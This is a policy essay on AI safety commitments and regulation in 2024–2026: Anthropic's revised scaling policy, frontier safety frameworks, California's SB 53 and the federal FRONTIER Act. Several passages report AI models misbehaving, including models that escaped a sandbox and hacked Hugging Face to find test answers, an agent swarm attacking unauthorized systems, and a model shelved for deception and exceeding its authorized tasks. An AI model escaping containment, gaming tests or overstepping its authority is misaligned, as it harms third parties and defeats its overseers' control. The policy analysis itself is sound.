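Several of the frameworks let a developer take account of its rivals. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened its exception so that it could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed one of the thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In that case it would press the US government to act. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. Google DeepMind's framework made the value of its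 protections depend partly on whether other developers adopted them. Meta achieved a similar result by treating a model as critically dangerous only if it would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe.

These clauses are sensible in that a company achieves little by withholding its model if a terrorist can already get help from another company's. But one careless developer gives a second company grounds to relax, and the second company's decision then gives grounds to a third. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the rival slows this process but doesn't rule it out. The reasoning is also much weaker for models that might escape human control, because a second uncontrolled model adds its own danger regardless of what the first is doing.

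### Anthropic's promise before 2026

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) shows that the company had loosened its policy several times before the large revision. In October 2024 it replaced tests fixed in advance with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, and it extended the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six. A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help, previously an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards, now only prompted more testing. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to withstand theft by sophisticated insiders.

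Anthropic gave technical reasons for most of these changes, and some of those reasons are convincing. Tests written in 2023 could miss dangers that appeared later, and the three-month schedule had led staff to test frequently rather than develop better methods. The company also added thresholds, including one for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Still, most of the edits gave it more room to decide that it could carry on.

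Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still contained the central promise, "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels.

### What replaced it

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, without that promise. Anthropic now divides its safeguards into plans it expects to carry out regardless of what its rivals do and recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally.

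The gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do itself is widest for the most dangerous models, such as one that could help a well-funded team create a weapon worse than any past pandemic. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that its release or theft would not make a catastrophe significantly more likely, which would probably require security good enough to resist state-backed thieves. Anthropic itself plans to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more kinds of request and to send policymakers advice on detecting such threats.

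Anthropic didn't weaken any safeguard already in place, and it added two new kinds of document. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, the company must assess the overall danger of its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why the benefits justify going ahead. If that explanation depends heavily on rivals posing similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission, must approve the report. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public goals that are explicitly not binding.

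The goals can still have an effect. In February 2026, Anthropic set a goal of finding more weaknesses in its biological and chemical weapons filters than all outside participants in its bug bounty program combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal in October, almost three months early. But the company had chosen a goal it was moderately confident of reaching. The old policy based its requirements on what would make a model safe rather than on what a company can manage in a year.

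Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both limited to "highly capable" models. Version 3.0 defined these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. The table compares Anthropic's old and new promises for cases where safeguards are inadequate.

| Competitive situation | Versions 2.0 to 2.2 | Version 3.0, for highly capable models |
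|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a clear lead | Stop until the safeguards are ready | Delay until the risk is contained or the lead is gone |
| Every close rival has strong safeguards | Stop until the safeguards are ready | Delay until Anthropic at least matches them |
| A close rival lacks such safeguards | May lower its own, while pressing the US government to act | No promise to delay |
| Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing | Stop until the safeguards are ready | No promise to delay |

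The old policy already let Anthropic continue if it was racing a careless rival. The larger change is in what Anthropic must do when it is unsure about its rivals. It used to have to stop unless it could point to a rival without equivalent safeguards, but now it has to stop only if it has "clear evidence" that nobody else is close or "strong evidence" that every close rival is being careful. Developers keep their unreleased models secret, so Anthropic will rarely have either kind of evidence, and it concedes that it often won't know enough to say whether one of these situations applies. The company promises no delay for a model that crosses the weapons threshold but isn't also highly capable.

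### The company's reasons

The main reason is a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while the others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the one that stopped will no longer be able to do safety research on the best models.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. Its thresholds had proved much harder to apply than it expected. By then its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such studies end. Meanwhile the federal government had turned toward competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to implement the strictest safeguards alone. RAND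 says its highest level of security for model weights is not currently possible, and expects that reaching it would require help from the national security agencies.

Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewrite, also argued that the old policy put pressure on staff to find that a model hadn't crossed a high threshold, because admitting that it had could have meant stopping for years. He expected the company to describe the danger more honestly when less was at stake.

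This last argument is the most persuasive because it applies even if everyone involved means well. The argument from ambiguity is weaker than it looks. If Anthropic can't tell whether its own model is dangerous, with full access to it, it will find it even harder to judge the safety of a competitor's secret model, and the new delay conditions depend on that judgment. The collective action problem is real, but critics pointed out that a careful developer becomes less careful when it matches a reckless rival's speed to stay competitive.

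Williams and Freund were unhappy about the change at first but became cautiously positive. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it would break. They worried that other developers would copy the weaker promise but not the new reports. They also thought that a company that blames its retreat on the lack of regulation should campaign harder for regulation, and that Anthropic could have made promises that are easy to keep and don't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

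Anthropic could instead have kept the promise until it needed the exception, and then announced that it was going ahead despite the danger. ARC Evals had recommended that kind of announcement in 2023. Williams and Freund thought it would tempt the company to understate how much danger its own model added. But such a public admission would probably have alarmed governments more than a paragraph in a quarterly report.

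### Had staff called the promise binding?

Many complaints about version 3.0 were about what Anthropic's employees had said before it. One critic reported hearing from staff more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company to the mast, like Odysseus sailing past the Sirens, and that outsiders should hold Anthropic to it. Others said that people had made career decisions based on that understanding.

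Karnofsky replied that a voluntary pause had never been a main goal of RSPs. He had wanted them to push companies to build safeguards, test ideas that could become law and create agreement about the risks. He also wished the first version had not so strongly implied a unilateral promise. He has a fair case about his own record, since his earlier writing openly discussed escape clauses. He said he had seen few specifics about who had promised what to whom.

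The critics have the stronger argument about the company as a whole. The exception was in a footnote, while the main text described a public commitment. Williams and Freund conclude that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and failed to correct it. Campos and others had also seen in 2023 that the board could change the policy whenever it liked, so the promise would last only as long as the company wanted to keep it. It would have been accurate to say that Anthropic intended to stop under certain conditions but might change its mind.

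### Later versions and a threshold crossed

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and kept the two delay conditions. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, added that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations, though it was already free to do so. Later that month, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers. This change is more useful because it takes a decision away from management.

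The company had trouble defining its threshold for automated research. From April, one way to meet it was for AI progress to reach double the rate expected without AI's help. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improved threefold in a year, ordinary progress would be

3 × 3 = 9-fold,

and double the rate would mean two such years in one, or

9 × 9 = 81-fold.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) made the test harder to meet. Progress must now also be twice as fast as the best sustained rate the company saw before AI contributed much to research. The threshold would not be crossed if AI tools merely made up for a slowdown from other causes. The revision also requires fewer employees to receive the completely unredacted Risk Reports: at least 200, rather than everyone with regular clearance.

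Anthropic decided in November that it had met even this narrower threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 securities filing in which the company based the decision on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though the company was uncertain.

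Under the 2025 policy, the closest equivalent to this finding would have required Anthropic to have security against state-backed thieves, or to stop if it didn't, unless it used its exception. Under the 2026 policy, the finding makes the roadmap goals apply and requires an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report. It requires a delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its close rivals are demonstrably careful. Anthropic removed the old promise less than nine months before it would have been tested.

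### The calls to slow down in 2026

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI developers renewed the demand for a slower pace in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Unlike the 2023 signatories, they asked for the means to slow down and set no date or length for a halt.

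Amodei took up the phrase in September. He was worried that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. Within 6 to 12 months, he feared, a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps:

- Each developer would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as its employees. Anthropic committed to this alone.
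- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

The first step addresses a weakness in every earlier version of the RSP, that outsiders had to take the company's word for most of what it reported. The second builds on the reasoning behind version 3.0, that one company can't slow the race by itself, by calling for what would solve the problem. It is also close to what critics of RSPs had wanted the company to say in 2023.

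On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a managed pace for the frontier as a whole. Amodei still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believed developers could build it safely.

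The most concrete part of Amodei's plan is the speed limit, which would require a developer that trains a frontier-advancing model to wait before using it to help build the next one. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic itself adopted 14 and attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month. Amodei said that the company might lengthen the wait and that even a short one prevents a new model from being used immediately to build its successor.

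Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the offer so inadequate that it left him nearly speechless. He supposed, optimistically, that six more generations of models would separate the start of rapid self-improvement from its most dangerous stage. On that assumption the waits would add up to

6 × 14 = 84 days,

compared with 360 to 540 days under Amodei's own recommendation. Even 84 is probably too high. Researchers can keep working during the wait, with the help of every older model, so each wait delays the next generation by less than two weeks.

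Anthropic lost more time to its other steps. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety work wasn't far enough along. It moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

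Anthropic argued in February against promising to stop alone, but by November it had partly done so without such a promise. This is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that a developer can act cautiously without a rigid commitment. It is weaker evidence about what would happen in a harder case, since the six-week delay is only a quarter as long as the pause the 2023 signatories wanted from everyone, and Anthropic can end it when it chooses.

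People who favor a real pause gave the November essay a mixed reception. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed it as a step in the right direction but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States could not slow down alone for long enough. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, American developers would resume, as slowly as they could without losing.

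Lifland and Amodei agree that China limits how long the United States can wait. They disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. Amodei had written in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, while Lifland doubts that anyone is a year or two from knowing how to align a superintelligent system. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei barely argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. A wait of 60 to 90 days per model makes sense only if the remaining safety problems are fairly close to a solution.

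Any wait longer than Anthropic's own 14-day wait will probably need a law, since the company has explained why it won't hold itself to strict limits that its rivals can ignore. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democratic leaders want to pass an AI bill in the new Congress, though the White House may resist.

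## Do the weaker measures change what developers do?

So far, weak measures seem to have changed what developers publish more than what they build. The leading signatories of the 2023 White House commitments have published evidence for at least two-thirds of what they promised, and a dozen companies have written safety frameworks. California's SB 53 has legally required such frameworks since January 2026, but no fines under it are publicly known, and its reporting rules missed one of the year's most alarming incidents. In the autumn, one company held back a model because of its own test results, and an outside evaluator found that another company had understated a risk.

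### Scores on the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments by July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company used outside red-teamers or had a program to detect insider threats. They searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point only where they found enough evidence. Two researchers independently scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or about 76%, and settled the rest with their coauthors.

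The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple, the last to sign, scored four points. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that joined that September averaged 44.6%.

Companies did best on promises that already served their interests. All 16 reported what their models could do, which advertises the models as much as it serves safety. The commitment to label AI-generated images and audio scored 92.2%, but companies that generated neither automatically got full marks. The eight that did averaged 83.9%.

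Companies scored lowest on the commitment to protect model weights, with 11 scoring zero. The paper's abstract gives an average score of 17% for this commitment and its body gives 22.9%, but the individual scores fit the lower figure. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, which they did through their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. They were also the only two whose red-teaming covered every risk on the White House's list.

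These scores measure public evidence rather than conduct. Only one of the eight commitments involved publishing anything, so a company that kept its excellent security secret would have scored zero for it. Other scores are probably too generous. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

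The study also doesn't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July signatories did better because their business practices already fitted the promises. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, all scored above 66%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. Companies that care enough about safety to join such a group might well have tested their models anyway. The 53% therefore measures visible compliance, and the commitments could have caused anywhere from most of it to almost none.

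The White House could have made this easier to find out, but it set up no way to monitor the promises, and many, such as "advancing privacy", were too vague to check. The researchers recommend that future signatories report after six months on what they did about each commitment, and in particular whether they changed anything because of it.

### Grades for the safety frameworks

The Seoul commitments of 2024 were easier to check in one respect, because companies promised to publish a document. Twelve developers published safety frameworks after the summit, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded them in December 2025. The graders, from SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyzes and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible.

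Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and most scored close to zero on looking for dangers not yet identified. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

Much of the companies' shortfall in SaferAI's ratings can't be blamed on immature science, though a skeptic could argue that they were bound to fail the standard SaferAI chose. One of the graders, Simeon Campos, called responsible scaling policies bad risk management in 2023, and he helped write the framework that the criteria follow. Nuclear operators have also had decades to develop their methods. But the graders calculated that a company copying the best practice of any competitor on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where the best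 existing practices would earn 75% and the median company got 20%. Governance measures such as appointing a risk officer or involving internal auditors don't require advances in AI research.

The grades apply to documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. Vague documents make it hard to tell which. Most frameworks say that the company "may consider" a serious step such as a pause, or will act "as appropriate", and leave it unclear who makes the final decision. A company can keep such a promise without ever pausing. This vagueness also makes it harder for California to fine a company for breaking its framework.

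The grading also came before the 2026 revisions, so Anthropic earned its 34% while it still promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind. By July 2026, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index had found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. The institute organized the 2023 pause letter, so it is hardly neutral, but Anthropic's own changelog supports the finding about Anthropic. Companies largely kept their promise to publish a framework, but they rewrote the promises in it as their models became more dangerous.

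### What SB 53 brought to light

The main developers already had frameworks when SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. The California Office of Emergency Services, on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, describes publishing a framework as an established voluntary practice among the major developers, but says that not all of them report consistently or sufficiently. The law's main contribution was therefore to stop a large developer from dropping its framework or openly ignoring it. It had less effect on the frameworks' contents, for which the bill set no particular standards, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted.

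Nobody outside the state government can yet say how many incidents developers have reported, because developers file their reports confidentially. CalMatters (2025) noted before the law took effect that it does not provide full public visibility. The California Office of Emergency Services must send the first official summary to the legislature, and the state's listing for *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives a due date of January 1, 2027.

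The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported on February 10 that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Such a breach could violate SB 53 and expose the company to millions of dollars in fines. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied, and there has been no public ruling.

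The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had predicted this kind of enforcement. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the law had no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, the alarm came from outsiders who had read OpenAI's documents. They could raise it partly because the company had published a framework to compare the release with, which is a modest point in favor of disclosure.

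### The hack that nobody had to report

A more serious test came in July, when OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from hacking so that the result would be accurate. It ran the models in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment whose only outside link was an internal service for fetching software packages. KQED reports that the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, might have the answers to the hacking test, and they broke into its systems with the help of stolen credentials. The campaign involved more than 17,000 automated actions.

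SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this to the state. According to KQED, this is because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) confirms that the state considered the hack below the reporting threshold. Senator Wiener told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong, but by September he was saying that Governor Newsom had made a mistake in preferring it to SB 1047.

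OpenAI disclosed the hack on July 21 and told the authorities. But Hugging Face had found the intrusion, shut it down and announced it five days earlier, before its source was publicly known. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, the public would have depended entirely on OpenAI to detect and disclose it. At the time, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had disclosed models escaping containment. Over the next two months, Meta and Google confirmed break-ins by their own models, according to CNN and The Indian Express. The other companies' silence in July was therefore not evidence that they had nothing to report.

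California's response relied mainly on older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena at the end of September. His department was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws more broadly (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16, Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Department of Justice, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

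California is suing OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its rules on public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The state alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of every incident it knew of. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and strengthened its safeguards. Its spokesperson also complained that the state had singled it out for a problem every major lab has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

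The fines available are small. The Unfair Competition Law allows $2,500 per violation, so if a court treated each of the 80 incidents as one violation, OpenAI would owe

80 × $2,500 = $200,000.

A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger sum. Bonta also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, which would matter far more to the company than $200,000.

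Bonta could have brought these claims even if California had never passed SB 53. The investigation used powers the state already had to obtain a figure for incidents that the 2026 reporting system had not made public. So the toughest action California took against a frontier developer in the law's first year is weak evidence that the law worked.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and a dozen colleagues (2026), takes a more favorable view of SB 53. It calls the law a critical first step and a way to generate evidence for later policy, and urges California to build up independent evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One coauthor, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, co-led the working group that designed the approach and has since joined Anthropic, so some sympathy for the law is to be expected. Generating evidence is still a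 fair standard for a disclosure law, and SB 53 failed it in the Hugging Face case, because the state had no right to a report about the kind of event that later policy needs to address. Even OpenAI seems to have thought the law too weak, since in August it asked California to add to it (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

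### A shelved model and an understated risk

OpenAI showed more restraint in September. Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

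The decision came from company policy. OpenAI ran the tests, set the standard and made the decision itself, and SB 53 doesn't ban releasing a dangerous model. The legal background may have helped, since Bonta's investigation was already under way and another release that went wrong would have been very damaging. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, because few customers want an agent that lies to them and exceeds its instructions. Still, a company that cared only about its release schedule could have patched the worst behavior and launched in October, which OpenAI didn't do. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and said that month that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

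The case shows that a developer can hold back a finished model without a law requiring it to, but not how reliably developers will do so. The public heard about the model that failed, but can't know how close other models came to failing or whether OpenAI would apply the same standard if a competitor were about to overtake it.

In November, METR showed why a company's own assessment may not be enough. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated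 the acceleration.

In this case, outside review produced the right answer, which Anthropic's own process had failed to do in August. Anthropic's policy made the review possible by producing a risk report that METR could criticize and by giving METR access to the data. No law required that access, and Anthropic could presumably have refused it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions mean that readers have to trust METR's judgment of the evidence, as they would have had to trust Anthropic's without the review.

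It is harder to say whether the review changed what Anthropic did. Five days later, the company announced that it had met its threshold for automated research. The timing suggests a connection but does little to prove one, and meeting the threshold seldom requires a halt. METR corrected the public account of a risk, but nothing obliged Anthropic to slow down as a result.

### When a weak floor lowers safety

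In all of these cases, the weak measure at worst did too little. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, describe how a weak rule could instead leave products less safe than no rule. In their mathematical model, an upstream developer builds a general-purpose AI model with safety level *a*. A downstream firm then adapts it, for instance into a medical screening tool, and may raise the safety to a final level *b*. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. Each company's cost is proportional to the square of the safety it adds, so each extra unit of safety costs more than the last.

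Suppose that revenue is 2 per unit of final safety, that the companies split it equally, and that both cost coefficients are 1. The payoffs are then

upstream: b − a²

downstream: b − (b − a)²

Without regulation, the downstream firm adds 0.5 to whatever safety level it receives, because adding more would cost more than it would earn. The upstream developer knows this, so it chooses its own safety level, *a*, to maximize (a + 0.5) − a², which gives a = 0.5. Final safety is 1.0, and each company earns 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75.

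Now suppose a regulator requires only the downstream firm to reach a safety level of 0.9, below the 1.0 that products already reach. The upstream developer can then invest nothing and leave the downstream firm to meet the requirement alone. The downstream firm would earn only 0.9 − 0.81 = 0.09, but that is better than leaving the market. The upstream developer earns 0.9 instead of 0.75 by investing nothing, so it does, and final safety falls from 1.0 to 0.9.

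Before the rule, if the upstream developer had invested nothing, the downstream firm would have stopped at 0.5 and both would have lost revenue. The floor now guarantees a decent product however little the upstream developer contributes.

With these numbers, any floor between 0.75 and 1.0 reduces safety. A floor below 0.75 changes nothing, because the upstream developer earns more by carrying on as before, and a floor above 1.0 forces safety up. The harmful floors are slightly below what companies already do, and they are the easiest for a legislature to pass. The table also includes two rules aimed at the upstream developer.

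| Rule | Upstream level | Final safety | Upstream payoff | Downstream payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Downstream floor of 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Upstream floor of 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Upstream floor of 0.6 and downstream floor of 1.2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

Under the last rule, products are safer and both companies earn more than they would without regulation. The companies could have agreed to these levels privately, but once the upstream developer had invested, the downstream firm would have been tempted to do less than it promised. The law removes that temptation, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may be why some companies ask for regulation.

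Laufer and colleagues prove that, whatever the exact numbers, some weak downstream floor will backfire if costs take this form and both companies get some of the revenue. They also simulate a version with three downstream industries, in which companies invest in performance as well as safety. A floor on the downstream firms alone reduced safety in two of the three industries.

This finding does not apply directly to SB 53 or the RAISE Act. Those laws require disclosure from upstream developers but set no minimum safety level that a developer could leave another firm to meet. In the model, a minimum safety level for the upstream developer alone raises safety. The argument applies better to proposals to regulate only the uses of AI, such as the one IBM's Christina Montgomery made to the Senate in 2023. A disclosure law could still make developers complacent through a different mechanism, for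 example if customers took a published framework as proof of safety. The model also assumes that a downstream firm can make up for any safety the upstream developer leaves out. No downstream firm could have done so in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests.

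## Do weak measures block stronger ones?

No weak AI rule has clearly blocked a stronger one so far, but in 2026 members of Congress proposed bills that would have openly barred states from going further than a federal law. Weak measures might also block stronger ones indirectly. Voters and officials may stop asking for a law once companies promise to behave well, and legislators may reject a strong bill more readily when a weaker law is already in force. There is little evidence that either has happened with AI, and some evidence suggests the opposite.

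### The ceiling in the June draft

Some members of Congress first tried to stop states from regulating AI without offering much in return. A 2025 budget bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). A compromise would have shortened the moratorium to five years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

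Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill that preempted state laws (Bullock 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed, and wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos had motivated her.

In early June 2026 they released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. Large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and let licensed outside auditors assess their precautions every six months. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, presented this as raising the leading state laws to national standards. In exchange, states would lose the power to enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years. Roll Call reports that CAISI, the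 federal body in charge, would also lose its authority after three years. Both the limit on states and CAISI's authority would then lapse unless Congress renewed them together.

The draft would have displaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's office also listed a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data. Bullock expected the courts to apply the draft more broadly, because they tend to consider a state law's effect as well as its wording. The Supreme Court once struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it effectively regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state law on children's chatbots might be struck down if a company could obey it only by changing how it trained the model. Bullock thought Texas's ban on developing AI to produce child sexual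 abuse material would almost certainly be struck down.

Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. NetChoice, a technology trade group, liked the general effort but called the audits aggressive. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one.

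Bullock worried less about losing the laws that states already had than about losing those they would otherwise pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029. States have found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws. A federal framework that was good enough for 2026 could therefore stay in place long after it had become inadequate for newer models, with no state able to fill the gap. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written.

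### What the FRONTIER Act narrowed and what it made permanent

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. It leaves states free to protect children, regulate companies that only use AI, and enforce general laws such as those against fraud. But the *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) bars states from imposing new duties on AI developers covering disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets.

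This won over some opponents. The consumer group Public Knowledge had opposed the June draft for reaching too far but backed the July bill, as Trahan's office announced in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. Bullock called it by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced in any jurisdiction, according to her office's *What They’re Saying*. That release collects favorable reactions, but Bullock had been willing to reject the earlier version.

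The bill was stronger than the state laws in several ways. *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that three of the bill's four kinds of reportable incident required no harm. One of the three was loss of control of a model, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face hack, which California's SB 53 didn't require. The deadline for reports was 72 hours, down from 15 days in the June draft. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and then for renewable periods of 90 days.

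But the July bill also removed the three-year limit on preemption. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that states would lose their powers immediately and permanently, while the federal audit market would take years to build. Suppose the president had signed the bill on January 1, 2027. If courts had read the clause as the sponsors intended, New York's RAISE Act would have become unenforceable the day it took effect. Large developers would have had until January 1, 2028 to publish a federal framework and hire a compliance auditor. The more demanding assessments, which apply only to the very largest developers, would have started later. If Commerce had taken its full 180 days to write rules and licensed an assessor the day it finished, those developers would have had until mid-2028 to hire one.

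The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which works on auditing, liked the bill but wanted state laws to remain in force until their federal replacements were ready. This seems an easy fix, because it would keep the sponsors' national standard and change only the date when that standard replaced state laws.

The bill would also preempt more than it regulates. Its federal duties apply only to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of those duties apply only if the developer has also spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. But its limit on state law protects anyone who builds an AI model. If a small company found a way to train a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, the bill would not require it to publish a safety framework, and states could not require one either. Commerce could raise the federal thresholds but not lower them. Only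 Congress could then require audits or disclosure to address Newsom's concern about small models.

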